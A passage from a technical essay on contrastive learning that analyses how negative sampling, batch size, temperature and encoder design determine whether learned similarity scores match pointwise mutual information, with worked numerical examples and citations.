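s(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y|D) + c(x)

Apart from c(x), this is the PMI within the dataset. It measures what x adds once you know which dataset x belongs to.

Suppose cooking photographs make up 1% of a collection. The caption "chopped onions" occurs only with them, while "a close-up" is equally common everywhere. For one cooking photograph, "chopped onions" is twice as likely as it is for cooking photographs on average, and "a close-up" is three times as likely. Among cooking photographs alone, the PMI is log 2 = 0.69 for "chopped onions" and log 3 = 1.10 for "a close-up", so "a close-up" ranks first. Over the whole collection, the PMI of "chopped onions" is log 200 = 5.30, because the caption is 100 times rarer there than among cooking photographs. The PMI of "a close-up"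 is still 1.10.

When each batch comes from a single dataset, training also never compares a cooking photograph with a caption that occurs only in a dataset about cars, so the score of such a pair depends entirely on how the encoders generalise. Under the symmetric loss, each dataset can have its own constant, as with the unconnected groups in the previous section.

*Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (2025) narrows the comparison further by sorting the training examples into communities of similar items and filling batches from these. The resulting model, with about 2 billion parameters, set a new best result for its size using batches of only 64. The score leaves out the part of the association between x and y that comes from the community they share, and this part grows as the communities get narrower.

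*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* describes drawing the negatives for each image x only from a "ball" of images whose embeddings lie close to that of x. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the loss still gives a lower bound on MI. The nearby negatives have higher scores, which increases the denominator of the softmax and lowers the estimate. The bound applies only to the average, and by the general formula the individual scores are not PMI.

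The restriction did improve the encoders. In one classification test, accuracy rose from 43.2% with unrestricted negatives to 45.3% with negatives from the ball, and to 46.6% when the ball excluded images from the same cluster as x. Negatives that take the score further from PMI can therefore produce a better encoder.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is an item that a model could easily mistake for the true partner. Developers usually mine them by ranking the collection for each query with an existing model and taking high-ranking items other than the known partner as negatives.

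Suppose each query has 999 in-batch negatives and one mined negative. A document has a marginal probability of one in a million, but mining picks it for this query 10% of the time. Its average probability across the 1,000 negatives is about 101 times its marginal probability, so the best score for this query-document pair is 4.6 nats below the pair's PMI. This may be useful for a search engine, since it pushes near misses down. But the shift depends on the mining model and differs from pair to pair, so no single constant can undo it.

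*KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025), a report on a family of text-embedding models, notes that hard negatives mined before training become less difficult as training goes on. The formula also accounts for this change, which would be expected if the scores of oversampled items fall towards their new targets.

*Giga-Embeddings* (2026) drops in-batch negatives after the first stage of training. Each query then has a fixed group of eight candidates, and the hard negatives for search come from a set range of ranks. If mining picks uniformly within that range, q is constant there, and differences between scores equal differences in log p(y|x), not in PMI. Documents outside the range are never negatives for that query, so the loss in this stage doesn't penalize high scores for them.

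Training can also weight random negatives by exp(β s(x, y)), so that those with high scores count for more. Suppose the optimiser treats the weights as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. The weighted negatives then act like draws from

q(y|x) = p(y) exp(β s(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this q into the general formula puts the score on both sides:

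s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) − β s(x, y) + a function of x

Solving for the score gives

s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (1 + β) + a function of x

With β = 1, the score advantage of "a dog" for the park shrinks from 0.693 to 0.347 nats. The order of the captions stays the same, and multiplying the scores by 1 + β restores the original differences. With many negatives, the gradient is proportional to that of the ordinary softmax loss with every score multiplied by 1 + β, so this kind of weighting amounts to training at a lower temperature. If the gradient also passes through the weights, the best score is no longer a rescaled PMI, and even a pair that never occurs gets a finite score.

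Schechter Vera and colleagues do hold the weights fixed, at exp(5 × cosine similarity), but they weight only the one mined negative for each query. The formula above doesn't apply to their model, because mining still has an unknown effect. If the same weight were applied to random negatives at a temperature of 0.02, the value in *Giga-Embeddings*, β would be 0.1 and differences in PMI would shrink by only 9%.

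### False negatives

A random caption sometimes happens to suit the image. Estimating PMI requires keeping such captions in the sample, although many papers call them false negatives and treat them as errors. "A dog" is the true caption of 40% of park images and makes up 25% of random captions, so the density ratio is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. Removing the random captions that suit a park would change the 25% and therefore the ratio.

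Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, aim for a different target. They assume that every item belongs to a hidden class and that the ideal negatives come only from other classes. If the class of x makes up a share w of the data, and its positives represent the whole class, the distribution of these ideal negatives is

q(y|x) = ( p(y) − w p(y|x) ) / (1 − w)

Without labels, Chuang and colleagues cannot sample from this distribution directly. Their loss instead averages exp s over random items, subtracts w times the average over positives, and divides by 1 − w. With r for the density ratio, the best score with many negatives is

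s(x, y) = log( (1 − w) r / (1 − w r) ) + c(x)

If the classes are kitchens and parks, w is 0.5, and the negatives for a park are the captions of kitchens, of which 90% are "a person" and 10% "a dog". "A dog" then scores 1.79 nats higher than "a person", instead of 0.69, because the score compares parks with kitchens rather than with the whole collection. PMI would still rank the captions for a given image in the same order, but the differences between scores are larger, especially at high density ratios. If the classes never overlap, the best score is infinite within a class and minus infinity outside it.

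Chuang and colleagues wanted better classifiers. Their loss improved accuracy by 4.26% on STL10, a set of photographs, and from 73.58% to 74.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It also beat the standard loss on four of six sentence-classification tasks.

Developers disagree about how much to remove. The first stage of *Giga-Embeddings* also uses other queries as negatives, and masks any negatives it detects as false. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) leaves out the other queries because potential false negatives among them hurt performance on most tasks. When the training pairs match queries only with documents, two queries are never a positive pair, so using them as negatives drives the score between them down without limit. This would not affect their scores with documents if every pair's score could be set independently. But a shared encoder makes the scores depend on one another, so pushing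 apart two queries with the same meaning also disturbs their scores with documents.

Schechter Vera and colleagues and Shanbhogue and colleagues both use a milder filter, which masks only negatives identical to the true partner. This hardly matters for long documents, which seldom repeat within a batch, but Shanbhogue and colleagues note that it is particularly relevant for classification, where there are few possible labels.

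In that case, masking can reverse the ranking. Suppose a park photograph has 100 in-batch negatives, about 75 of them "a person" and 25 "a dog". The mask removes every copy of the true caption, which leaves about 25 negatives when the true caption is "a person" and about 75 when it is "a dog". Without the mask, the copies of "a person" would lower that caption's score even when it is correct, which is how the loss discounts common captions.

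Minimising the expected loss with the mask puts "a person" ahead by about 2.5 nats, although PMI favours "a dog" by 0.69. This order is right for guessing the caption, but the gap matches neither PMI nor log p(y|x), under which "a person" would lead by 0.41 nats. The gap also depends on batch size, and would be about 4.8 nats with 1,000 negatives.

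## How many negatives and how many training pairs

With the mask just described, the best score depends on batch size. Under the ordinary softmax loss, the best score is the same for any number of candidates K, and under the binary loss, the number of negatives k only shifts it by −log k. Adding negatives therefore doesn't bring the target closer to PMI under either loss, but it changes which errors a restricted model makes, how much MI the loss value can show, and how noisy training is. The number of training pairs n is a separate problem, because nearly every item in most image-caption datasets occurs only once.

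### How K weights the errors of a restricted model

A model that cannot represent PMI exactly has to trade some errors against others, and K affects the terms of the trade. Suppose a caption makes up 1% of all captions, and the model's score for it with a certain image is wrong by 3 nats, while its scores for all other captions are right. The error adds the following amounts to the softmax loss for that image, in nats:

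| PMI of the caption | Model's score | Extra loss, K = 2 | Extra loss, very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.906 |
| −5 | −2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A PMI of 4 means that the caption is the true partner of this image 55% of the time. With K = 2, the caption has to score higher than only one random caption, and a score of 1 is usually enough. With very many candidates, it is compared with all the other captions together, and a score of 1 gives it a total probability of only 6%. The error at a PMI of −5 adds almost nothing to the loss for either K, since it takes only about 0.1% of the probability away from the other captions.

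This weighting can change the best restricted score considerably. Suppose 1% of images show snow, 1% of captions read "a ski lift", and half of the snow images have that caption. The PMI of "a ski lift" is then 4.60 nats higher than that of the other captions for snow images, and 0.69 nats lower for all other images. If the model is restricted so that these two gaps must be equal in size, the best gap is 1.09 nats with K = 2 and 2.35 nats with very many candidates. A larger K therefore fits the strong association more closely, even though it applies to only 1% of images.

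The number of negatives also affects training. The negatives in a batch give a random estimate of the softmax denominator, and *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why more negatives help later classification. Ryu and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, using their loss that includes the answer "none of the candidates" and has the same best score for every K. The encoder reached 65.7% accuracy with 255 candidates and 61.7% with one.

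### The log K ceiling

Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log K minus the softmax loss, where K is the number of candidates, is a lower bound on the mutual information between x and y. The loss cannot be negative, so this estimate cannot exceed log K, however strongly x and y depend on each other. The limit is 4.16 nats for 64 candidates and 10.4 nats for CLIP's batches of 32,768.

*A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues, 2026) derives the bound by placing the true partner of x in one of K slots at random. Together, x and the candidates carry information about the slot only through the dependence between x and its partner, so this information is at most the MI. It is also at most log K, the entropy of a choice among K equally likely slots. A classifier with loss L has recovered at least log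 K − L of this information.

The estimate is too low even when the MI is far below log K. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) makes the shortfall explicit for the task of choosing among K images for a caption. It replaces the unknown marginal p(y) with m(y), the average of p(y|x) over the K images in the batch. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of one distribution from another is the average of the logarithm of their ratio, taken under the first. MI is then the sum of two terms:

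MI = average KL divergence of p(y|x) from m(y) + average KL divergence of m(y) from p(y)

The first term is the highest value that log K minus the loss can reach. It cannot exceed log K, because p(y|x) makes up one K-th of m(y) and is therefore at most K times m(y). The second term is the shortfall, which is positive for every finite K unless x and y are independent. In the kitchen-and-park table, the estimate with K = 2 is at most 0.032 nats, about half of the true 0.063, even though the upper limit of log 2 is 0.69.

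Ryu and colleagues conclude that the softmax loss measures a K-way version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart distributions are, rather than MI. The K candidates have one joint distribution for each slot that could hold the true partner, and the divergence is the average KL divergence of these K distributions from their mean. Log K minus the loss is at most this divergence, and equals it only if exp s is proportional to the density ratio.

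They also give a sharper ceiling than log K, which in nats is

MI − log( 1 + (exp(MI) − 1) / K )

This formula does not hold for every distribution. For a true MI of 2 bits, it gives a maximum estimate of 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. Suppose images and captions come in four equally common kinds, and every caption matches its image's kind, so that MI is 2 bits. With K = 4, the best score narrows the choice to the candidates of the right kind. If j of the three negatives are also of that kind, the loss is log₂(1 + j) bits, which averages 0.68. The estimate is therefore 1.32 bits with K = 4, and it is 1.97 bits with K = 64, both above the formula's maximum.

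The figure of 1.19 comes from putting the average of j, 0.75, inside the logarithm, which overstates the average loss. The K-way divergence and the shortfall at every finite K are unaffected, but the size of the shortfall depends on the distribution as well as on MI and K.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested the softmax estimate on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, whose MI has an exact formula. They used 128 pairs per training step, so the estimate could not exceed 4.85 nats.

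| True MI (nats) | Softmax estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 |

The ceiling limits this estimate of the average, not individual scores. With K = 2, the best score for a pair with a PMI of 15 nats is still 15 plus c(x). But a loss near zero shows only that the estimate has reached log K. *MSAlign* (2026), which matches molecules to their mass spectra, gives an extreme example. If a dataset contains many different molecular masses, random negatives are so easy to reject that a trivial scorer can bring the in-batch loss close to zero, even though it never picks the right molecule from the candidates in the retrieval test.

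Splitting the MI into parts can raise the ceiling. Sordoni and colleagues take a reduced version x′ of an image, for example with some pixels hidden. They estimate the MI between x′ and y, then the MI that the full image adds once x′ is known. Each part has its own ceiling of log K, so the total estimate for N parts can reach N log K. Estimating the second part requires negatives that are plausible given x′, which are harder to obtain than random ones.

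The bound also requires independent negatives. If a batch contains related items, as it does when developers fill it with similar examples, the batch as a whole can carry more information about y than x does alone. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that the estimate is then neither a lower nor an upper bound on the MI between x and y.

### Limits on any guaranteed estimate

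A different loss can avoid the log K ceiling, but the sample size n also imposes a limit. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that computes a lower bound on the MI from n pairs and guarantees, for every distribution, that the bound holds at least 99% of the time. They prove that for n ≥ 50 the computed bound is at most 2 log n + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, whatever network or amount of computing the method uses. For 400 million pairs, the limit is 44.6 nats. A method would need about 10²² pairs to guarantee a lower bound as high as the 106 nats in the Gaussian test. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the problem as requiring a sample size exponential in the MI.

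The reason is clearest in a related theorem about KL divergence. MI is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of pairs from the distribution of random pairings. Suppose we know the joint distribution completely but have only n samples of random pairings. Consider a mixture that gives a true pair with probability 1/n and a random pairing otherwise. Any pair is at most n times as likely under the joint distribution as under the mixture, so the divergence of the joint distribution from the mixture is at most log n. But with probability at least one quarter, n samples from the mixture are all random pairings, and we cannot tell that they came from the mixture. A method that must not overestimate the divergence from the mixture therefore cannot safely report more than log n for the divergence from random pairings.

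This argument applies only to estimates with a guarantee. A plug-in estimate averages the learned scores over positive pairs, after removing the offset. Ryu and colleagues point out that it can exceed log n, but it can also be too high. Computing this estimate requires a score without an unknown c(x), such as one from the binary loss or from their modified softmax loss.

McAllester and Stratos give up the guarantee in another way. They train one model to predict an item on its own and another to predict it from its partner, then subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. On the Gaussian pairs with 106.29 nats of MI, this gave 104.18. On real text it gave 54.7 bits for English-German translation pairs and 120.3 bits for pairs of related news articles. For shuffled pairs, whose true MI is zero, it gave −2.6 and −2.4 bits, so errors of a few bits are possible. If the translation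 figure is roughly right, an estimate from the softmax loss with 32,768 candidates could reach at most 15 bits, little more than a quarter of the MI.

### The limit of many negatives

The softmax loss grows like log K as candidates are added, so its limit is finite only after subtracting log K. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, prove that the difference approaches

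−(average of s(x, y) over positive pairs) + average over x of log( average of exp s(x, y′) over random y′ )

The average of exp PMI(x, y) over random partners y is 1, so if s(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + c(x), the second term is the average of c(x). The first term is −MI minus that same average. The two terms therefore sum to −MI, the lowest limit any score can reach.

Wang and Isola study the case where s is a cosine similarity divided by τ and both items use the same encoder. The first term is lowest when the two items of every positive pair have the same embedding, which they call alignment. The second is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity. An encoder with both properties would give every positive pair a score of 1/τ, regardless of its PMI.

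The embeddings can therefore retain degrees of association only where the alignment and uniformity terms conflict. The terms conflict when each positive pair is two altered copies of one photograph from a finite set, because alignment gives all copies of a photograph the same embedding, and a finite set of points cannot cover the sphere evenly.

Wang and Isola show that the distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of negatives. Whiteley improves this to 1/k, where k counts the negatives only. Let L(k) be the loss minus log k, and L(∞) its limit. For any encoder with unit-length embeddings,

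−log( 1 + exp(2/τ) / k ) ≤ L(∞) − L(k) ≤ (exp(2/τ) − 1)² / (8k)

For τ = 0.5, exp(2/τ) is 54.6 and the upper bound is 359/k, which is 1.4 nats with 255 negatives and 0.011 nats with 32,767. For τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, exp(2/τ) is 2.6 × 10¹² and the upper bound is about 8 × 10²³/k. With 32,767 negatives, that is 2.5 × 10¹⁹ nats, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Whiteley also proves that the difference never exceeds 2/τ, which is 28.6 nats at this temperature. The 1/k bound is smaller than that only with more than about 3 × 10²² negatives.

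A better proof would not remove the problem for every encoder, because Whiteley constructs an example in which the difference depends exponentially on 1/τ for large k. This happens because rare, high-scoring negatives can dominate the average of exp s. Suppose one caption in a million has a cosine of 1 with an image and all the others have a cosine of 0. At τ = 0.07, the rare caption contributes 1.6 to the average, and all the others together contribute 1. Only about 3% of batches with 32,767 negatives contain the rare caption, and the rest miss more than half of the average. Trained models need not behave this badly, but at low temperatures a large batch does not guarantee that the loss is near its limit.

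### Leaving the positive out of the denominator

The softmax denominator includes the true partner, which weakens training once the model usually gets the answer right. The gradient equals the one the loss would have without the true partner in the denominator, multiplied by the model's probability of a wrong answer. If the true partner scores 10 nats above each of 127 negatives, this factor is 0.006. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic then corrupt the weak gradient. The paper proposes a loss called FlatNCE, whose gradient leaves out the true partner's term in the denominator, and reports consistent improvements over the ordinary softmax loss on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

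Whiteley shows that dropping the positive from the denominator also keeps L(k) from exceeding L(∞), while the upper bound on their difference stays the same. The loss can now be negative, which removes the log K ceiling. However, log k minus the loss can now exceed the MI, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

The change also alters the best score when k is finite, which matters more for reading scores as PMI. With one negative, the loss is s(x, y′) − s(x, y). For a park, widening the lead of "a dog" over "a person" always lowers the expected loss, so no finite score is best. With two negatives, the best lead is 2.20 nats, but the PMI difference is only 0.69. For a kitchen, "a person" also leads by 2.20 nats, but the PMI difference is 1.10, so the scores don't show that the two associations differ in strength.

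These discrepancies shrink as k grows, but a pair whose density ratio exceeds k has no finite best score. Its caption is the true partner of x more often than it appears among the k negatives, so raising its score always lowers the loss. With 255 negatives, this affects every pair with a PMI above 5.5 nats. A similarity function with a limited range keeps the score finite, but the score it settles at is not the PMI.

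### Training pairs that occur only once

The analysis so far assumes that the training distribution is the true one. In a real collection of n pairs where each image and each caption occurs once, an unrestricted score recovers no more than counting the pairs would. Trained with negatives from the whole collection, it approaches log n for every observed pair and minus infinity for every other combination, up to the usual offset.

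Such a score reflects only which pairs were in the training set, not the population they came from. Adding negatives from the same collection cannot help, because it only makes the model fit those pairs more exactly. McAllester and Stratos describe a similar failure for another MI estimator. If a score takes its maximum value on every observed pair and zero on every random pairing, the MI estimate equals that maximum, whatever the true MI.

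To recover population PMI, the encoders must treat different items alike. Suppose 10,000 image-caption pairs follow the kitchen-and-park table, but every photograph and every wording is unique. Encoders that recognise only kitchens, parks, people and dogs pool the pairs into the four cells of the table. The smallest cell, kitchens with dogs, gets about 500 pairs, and its estimated PMI has a standard error of about 0.04 nats. Encoders that distinguish every photograph have only one pair per image and no basis for an estimate. However, encoders that pool the pairs can no longer detect that one kitchen has a dog bed in the corner. How well the scores match PMI thus depends on whether the way the encoders group items fits the data, which cannot be determined from the training loss alone.

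### What generalisation bounds guarantee

A generalisation bound limits how much higher a model's loss can be on new data than on its training data. The bound of Saunshi and colleagues (2019) contained a factor of √k, which suggested that more negatives make overfitting worse, contrary to practical experience. Later work weakened this dependence. Whiteley obtains a bound in which the negatives enter only through an average, so it settles down as k grows. Apart from constants and a term for the size of the inputs, the main part is proportional to

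(1/τ) × √(number of parameters / n)

The bound gets worse at low temperatures and does not depend directly on the embedding dimension. It assumes that the network's output changes smoothly with its parameters and that every training example has its own independent set of negatives. In-batch sampling violates the second assumption.

For large networks the bound guarantees very little, as Whiteley acknowledges. With 100 million parameters, 400 million training examples and τ = 0.07, its main term exceeds 1,000 nats unless the input and smoothness terms are very small. Random variation in the sample contributes about 0.012 nats at a confidence level of 95%, so almost all of the bound comes from allowing for every function the network could have learned. Even a tight bound on the loss would leave some PMI values uncertain, since an error of 3 nats at a PMI of −5 adds only 0.001 nats to the loss.

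Other bounds are meant to describe what makes a learned function generalise. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss of a classifier built on the embeddings by the sum of the contrastive loss, a finite-sample error, and a quantity called internal discrepancy. For an image, the discrepancy is the distance between the average embedding of its possible positive partners and the average embedding of its class. It is zero if the partners are random members of the class, and large if crops of each photograph form their own cluster far from the rest of the class.

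The contrastive loss does not control this distance. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a small loss and assumptions about the data cannot explain why contrastive learning succeeds without assumptions about the network as well. One encoder can place photographs of a class close together while another with the same loss scatters them, and only the first makes the class easy to learn from a few labels.

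## Choosing the similarity function: range and symmetry

Even with unlimited data and embeddings of any dimension, the formula that turns two embeddings into a score rules out some PMI tables. With cosine similarity, the temperature limits how much scores can differ. If both items go through the same encoder, the scores must also satisfy a symmetry condition that some very simple tables violate.

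### How far apart two cosine scores can be

Cosine scores lie between −1/τ and 1/τ, so two of them can differ by at most 2/τ. None can match the PMI of a pair that never occurs, which is minus infinity. Unnormalised inner products are unbounded, because longer vectors can give scores of larger magnitude, but they can only approach minus infinity, since finite vectors always give a finite score.

Whiteley expresses the restriction in terms of probabilities. A model's scores imply a conditional distribution

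p̂(y|x) = p(y) exp s(x, y) / (average of exp s(x, y′) over random y′)

Both exp s(x, y) and the average in the denominator lie between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ), so for every encoder

exp(−2/τ) p(y) ≤ p̂(y|x) ≤ exp(2/τ) p(y)

At τ = 0.5, no caption can be more than 55 times as likely with a particular image as it is overall. The density ratios of two captions for the same image can also differ by at most this factor. For one caption's ratio to be a million times the other's, 2/τ must be at least log 10⁶ = 13.8, so τ can be at most 0.145. At τ = 0.145, the image embedding must point in the same direction as the first caption's embedding and exactly opposite to the second's.

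### The average gap over many items

An image cannot be opposite to every wrong caption if those captions must also differ from one another. Suppose there are n equally common images, each with its own caption, and all mismatched pairs are equally rare. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the unit-length embeddings of image i and its caption, and let ū and v̄ be their averages over all n items. Expanding the sums gives

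average matched cosine − average mismatched cosine = Σ (uᵢ − ū)·(vᵢ − v̄) / (n − 1)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the square root of the product of Σ|uᵢ − ū|² and Σ|vᵢ − v̄|². Each of these two sums is at most n because the vectors have unit length, so the difference is at most n/(n − 1). It reaches this value when each image has the same embedding as its caption and the embeddings average to zero.

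The usable spread of the cosine is at most 2 for two items, but only 1.001 for 1,000 items. In a large collection, the usable spread of the scores is therefore close to 1/τ, half the 2/τ expected from the cosine's full range. Suppose each of 1,000 images appears with its own caption 99.9% of the time, and otherwise with one of the other 999 at random. A matched pair is then about a million times as likely as any particular mismatched pair, and τ must be at most 0.072 for the scores to represent that ratio.

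If matched pairs have identical embeddings, the cosines of mismatched pairs average at least −1/(n − 1). In *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) prove that when training uses the whole dataset at once, matched pairs cannot be perfectly aligned if the similarities of mismatched pairs fall below a threshold. They also show that smaller batches make the similarities of mismatched pairs vary more. In the example with 1,000 images, all mismatched pairs have the same PMI, so any such variation is an error.

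The inequality holds for any K pairs, so it also limits the loss on every training batch. Since the softmax loss is convex in the scores, its average over a batch of K pairs is at least

log( 1 + (K − 1) exp(−K / ((K − 1)τ)) )

With 256 pairs and τ = 0.5, the loss cannot fall below 3.56 nats, however good the encoders are. The MI estimate, log K minus the loss, is then at most 1.98 nats, and at this temperature it stays below 2 nats for every batch size. A high temperature can therefore limit the estimate to well below log K. At τ = 0.07, the lowest possible loss for 256 pairs is only 0.00015 nats, so the scores' inability to reach minus infinity has almost no effect on the minimum loss.

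### Learned temperatures and the cap in CLIP

CLIP adjusts τ during training. Lowering τ magnifies all differences between scores, which reduces the loss when the true partner has the highest cosine and can increase it when a wrong candidate does. If captions fit several images, these effects can balance at some positive τ. If the encoders give the true partner the highest cosine for every training example, lowering τ always reduces the loss.

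The cap of 100 on 1/τ stops this decline. At the cap, the average gap between matched and mismatched pairs can still be about 100 nats in a large collection. This is about five times the PMI of 19.8 nats estimated by counting for each observed pair among 400 million, so the cap still allows a wide enough range for realistic PMI values. However, a low temperature turns small errors in the cosine into large errors in the score.

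With separate encoders for images and captions, these limits on range are the only restriction that cosine similarity imposes. To reproduce any table of inner products between vectors of length at most M, we can divide every vector by M and append two coordinates, one nonzero only for images and the other nonzero only for captions, with values that give every vector length 1. The new coordinates add nothing to the inner product of an image and a caption, so each cosine equals the original inner product divided by M². Setting τ to 1/M² restores the original scores.

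Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, object that a similar conversion changes the ranking. Their version uses the same extra coordinate for both sides, and the product of the two values in it adds an unwanted term to the score. Using two extra coordinates avoids this problem, so suitable embeddings exist, but training may not find them.

### One encoder for both items

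When both items are of the same kind, such as two crops of a photograph, one encoder f usually handles both. The score f(x)·f(x′)/τ is then the same in either order, so it cannot represent, for example, that "Kong" follows "Hong" far more often than "Hong" follows "Kong".

Even if the order of the items does not matter, the table of scores must be positive semi-definite. This means that for any items x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

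Σ cᵢ cⱼ s(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all i and j. The condition holds because the sum equals the squared length of Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ), divided by τ. Okuno, Kim and Shimodaira (2018), in *Graph Embedding with Shifted Inner Product Similarity and Its Improved Approximation Capability*, also give the converse: with enough dimensions and a large enough network, inner products can approximate any positive semi-definite similarity as closely as desired.

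A shared encoder makes the score symmetric, which makes it easier to interpret as PMI. The one-directional softmax loss is minimized by PMI + c(x) for any function c. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that if the score is symmetric, c(x) must be constant, because PMI is symmetric too. The score then equals PMI up to a constant, provided the encoder can represent such a score.

Sometimes it cannot. Suppose two words occur mostly with each other and rarely with themselves, as "Hong" and "Kong" do within a short window:

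| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability with x₁ | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Joint probability with x₂ | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| PMI with x₁ | −1.609 | 0.588 |
| PMI with x₂ | 0.588 | −1.609 |

With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, the sum for the PMI table is 2 × (−1.609) − 2 × 0.588 = −4.39. Adding a constant C to every entry changes the sum by C + C − 2C = 0, so no offset makes this table representable in any dimension. The best a shared encoder can do is give both words the same embedding, which makes all scores equal and leaves the softmax loss no lower than guessing. With many candidates, an unrestricted score would lower the loss from that level by the MI of the table, 0.368 nats.

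Independent crops of the same photograph avoid this failure. Their table of density ratios is always positive semi-definite, so the PMI of two different crops is at most the average of each crop's PMI with itself. However, three kinds of crop can still be incompatible.

Suppose a collection contains two equally common photographs, and half of the crops from each show plain sky. Of the remaining crops, 99% show a dog and 1% a car in the first photograph, and the reverse in the second. The PMI of sky with anything is 0, that of dog with dog is 0.67, and that of dog with car is −3.23. A shared encoder with these scores, plus any constant, would have

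distance between two embeddings, squared = τ × ( s(x, x) + s(x′, x′) − 2 s(x, x′) )

In units of √τ, dog and car would each be 0.82 from sky but 2.79 from each other. The triangle inequality allows at most 1.64 between dog and car, so no such embeddings exist. A cosine must also give every item the same score with itself, 1/τ, but here the PMI of sky with itself is 0 and that of dog with itself is 0.67.

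### A sufficient condition and its cost

Proposition F.1 of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* states that a shared encoder can represent PMI plus a constant exactly if each item's density ratio with itself is large enough. Suppose that, among N items, the density ratio of every two different items lies between ρ and ρ exp(δ), so δ is the spread of their PMI values. Then a self-ratio of at least ρ exp(Nδ) for every item is large enough. The proposition also assumes that different items never co-occur more often than chance, but the proof does not use this assumption.

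The proof uses a constant C that makes all entries between different items zero or negative while keeping the sum of every row non-negative. Each diagonal entry is then at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with this property is positive semi-definite.

The factor exp(Nδ) makes the condition hard to meet. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common items, and each occurs with itself half of the time and with the others almost equally often. The density ratio is then 500 for an item with itself and about 0.5 for two different items. The condition requires exp(1000δ) to be at most about 1,000, so δ can be at most 0.007. With a million items, the limit is 0.000014. The guarantee therefore covers only tables in which all different items are almost equally associated, and such tables have little of the variation in association that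 makes PMI useful.

The paper calls the condition "somewhat strict" and notes that convergence does not require an exact representation. The condition is also far from necessary, because it allows for the worst arrangement of the deviations. If the deviations were random and uniform, their largest effect would grow roughly with √N instead of N, and a δ of about 0.4 would be tolerable for 1,000 items. Real associations form clusters, so the true tolerance depends on their structure.

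### Richer scores and their cost at search time

Two separate encoders solve the two-word example in one dimension. The words have the embeddings 1 and −1 when they appear as x, and −1 and 1 when they appear as y. At τ = 0.91, the scores equal PMI + 0.51. With enough dimensions, separate encoders can represent any finite table, including an asymmetric one. A single network can serve as both encoders if its input includes a label for the item's role, such as question or answer.

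Okuno and colleagues keep the shared encoder and add a learned bias for each item, which gives the score f(x)·f(x′) + u(x) + u(x′). The inequality above must still hold whenever the numbers cᵢ sum to zero, because the biases then cancel. Similarities that satisfy this weaker requirement are called conditionally positive definite. They include the negative squared distance, which a plain inner product from a shared encoder cannot approximate well in any dimension. The two-word example used 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the score still cannot represent it after biases are added.

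Okuno and colleagues tested the biases by reconstructing links between 4,027 animal nouns in the dictionary WordNet, where a general term such as "mammal" links to many specific ones. With 20 numbers per word, the probability that a linked pair scored above an unlinked one was 0.79 for the inner product alone and 0.99 with biases. On links between co-authors, it was 0.90 for both methods. The researchers sampled negatives without regard to how many links each word has, so the biases may have helped mainly by capturing that number.

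*Representation Learning with Weighted Inner Product for Universal Approximation of General Similarities* (2019) notes that an inner product cannot represent some similarities even with biases, and proposes weighting each coordinate's contribution. Negative weights solve the two-word example. With embeddings 1 and −1 and a weight of −1, each word scores low with itself and high with the other. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* instead represents each item by several weighted points and compares the points with a nonlinear function.

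The most flexible option is a joint network that takes both items as input and outputs a score. Okuno and colleagues note that a large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous similarity, but they still prefer inner products because the embeddings are useful on their own. Inner products are also better suited to search.

| Score | Finite tables it can match, given enough dimensions | Work for each query |
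|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, inner product | Positive semi-definite | Encode the query, then one inner product per stored item |
| Shared encoder with biases | Conditionally positive definite | The same, with one extra coordinate |
| Shared encoder with signed weights | Any symmetric table | The same, after multiplying the query by the weights |
| Two encoders, inner product | Any table | The same as for a shared encoder |
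| Two encoders, cosine | Any table, if τ can be low enough | The same as for a shared encoder |
| Joint network | Any table | One run of the network per stored item |

For ten million stored items with 768 dimensions, comparing a query with every item takes about 7.7 billion multiplications, and an index can avoid most of them. A joint network would have to run ten million times, because it cannot process the stored items before it sees the query. This makes it practical mainly for rescoring a short list found by an embedding search.

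### Cosine and inner products in practice

Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, report that cosine similarity gives better representations than the inner product, even though the inner product has unlimited range and cosine cannot span the range of PMI. In their analysis, different photographs never share a crop, so PMI is log n for two crops of the same photograph and minus infinity for crops of different photographs. They conclude that learning good representations does not require learning PMI.

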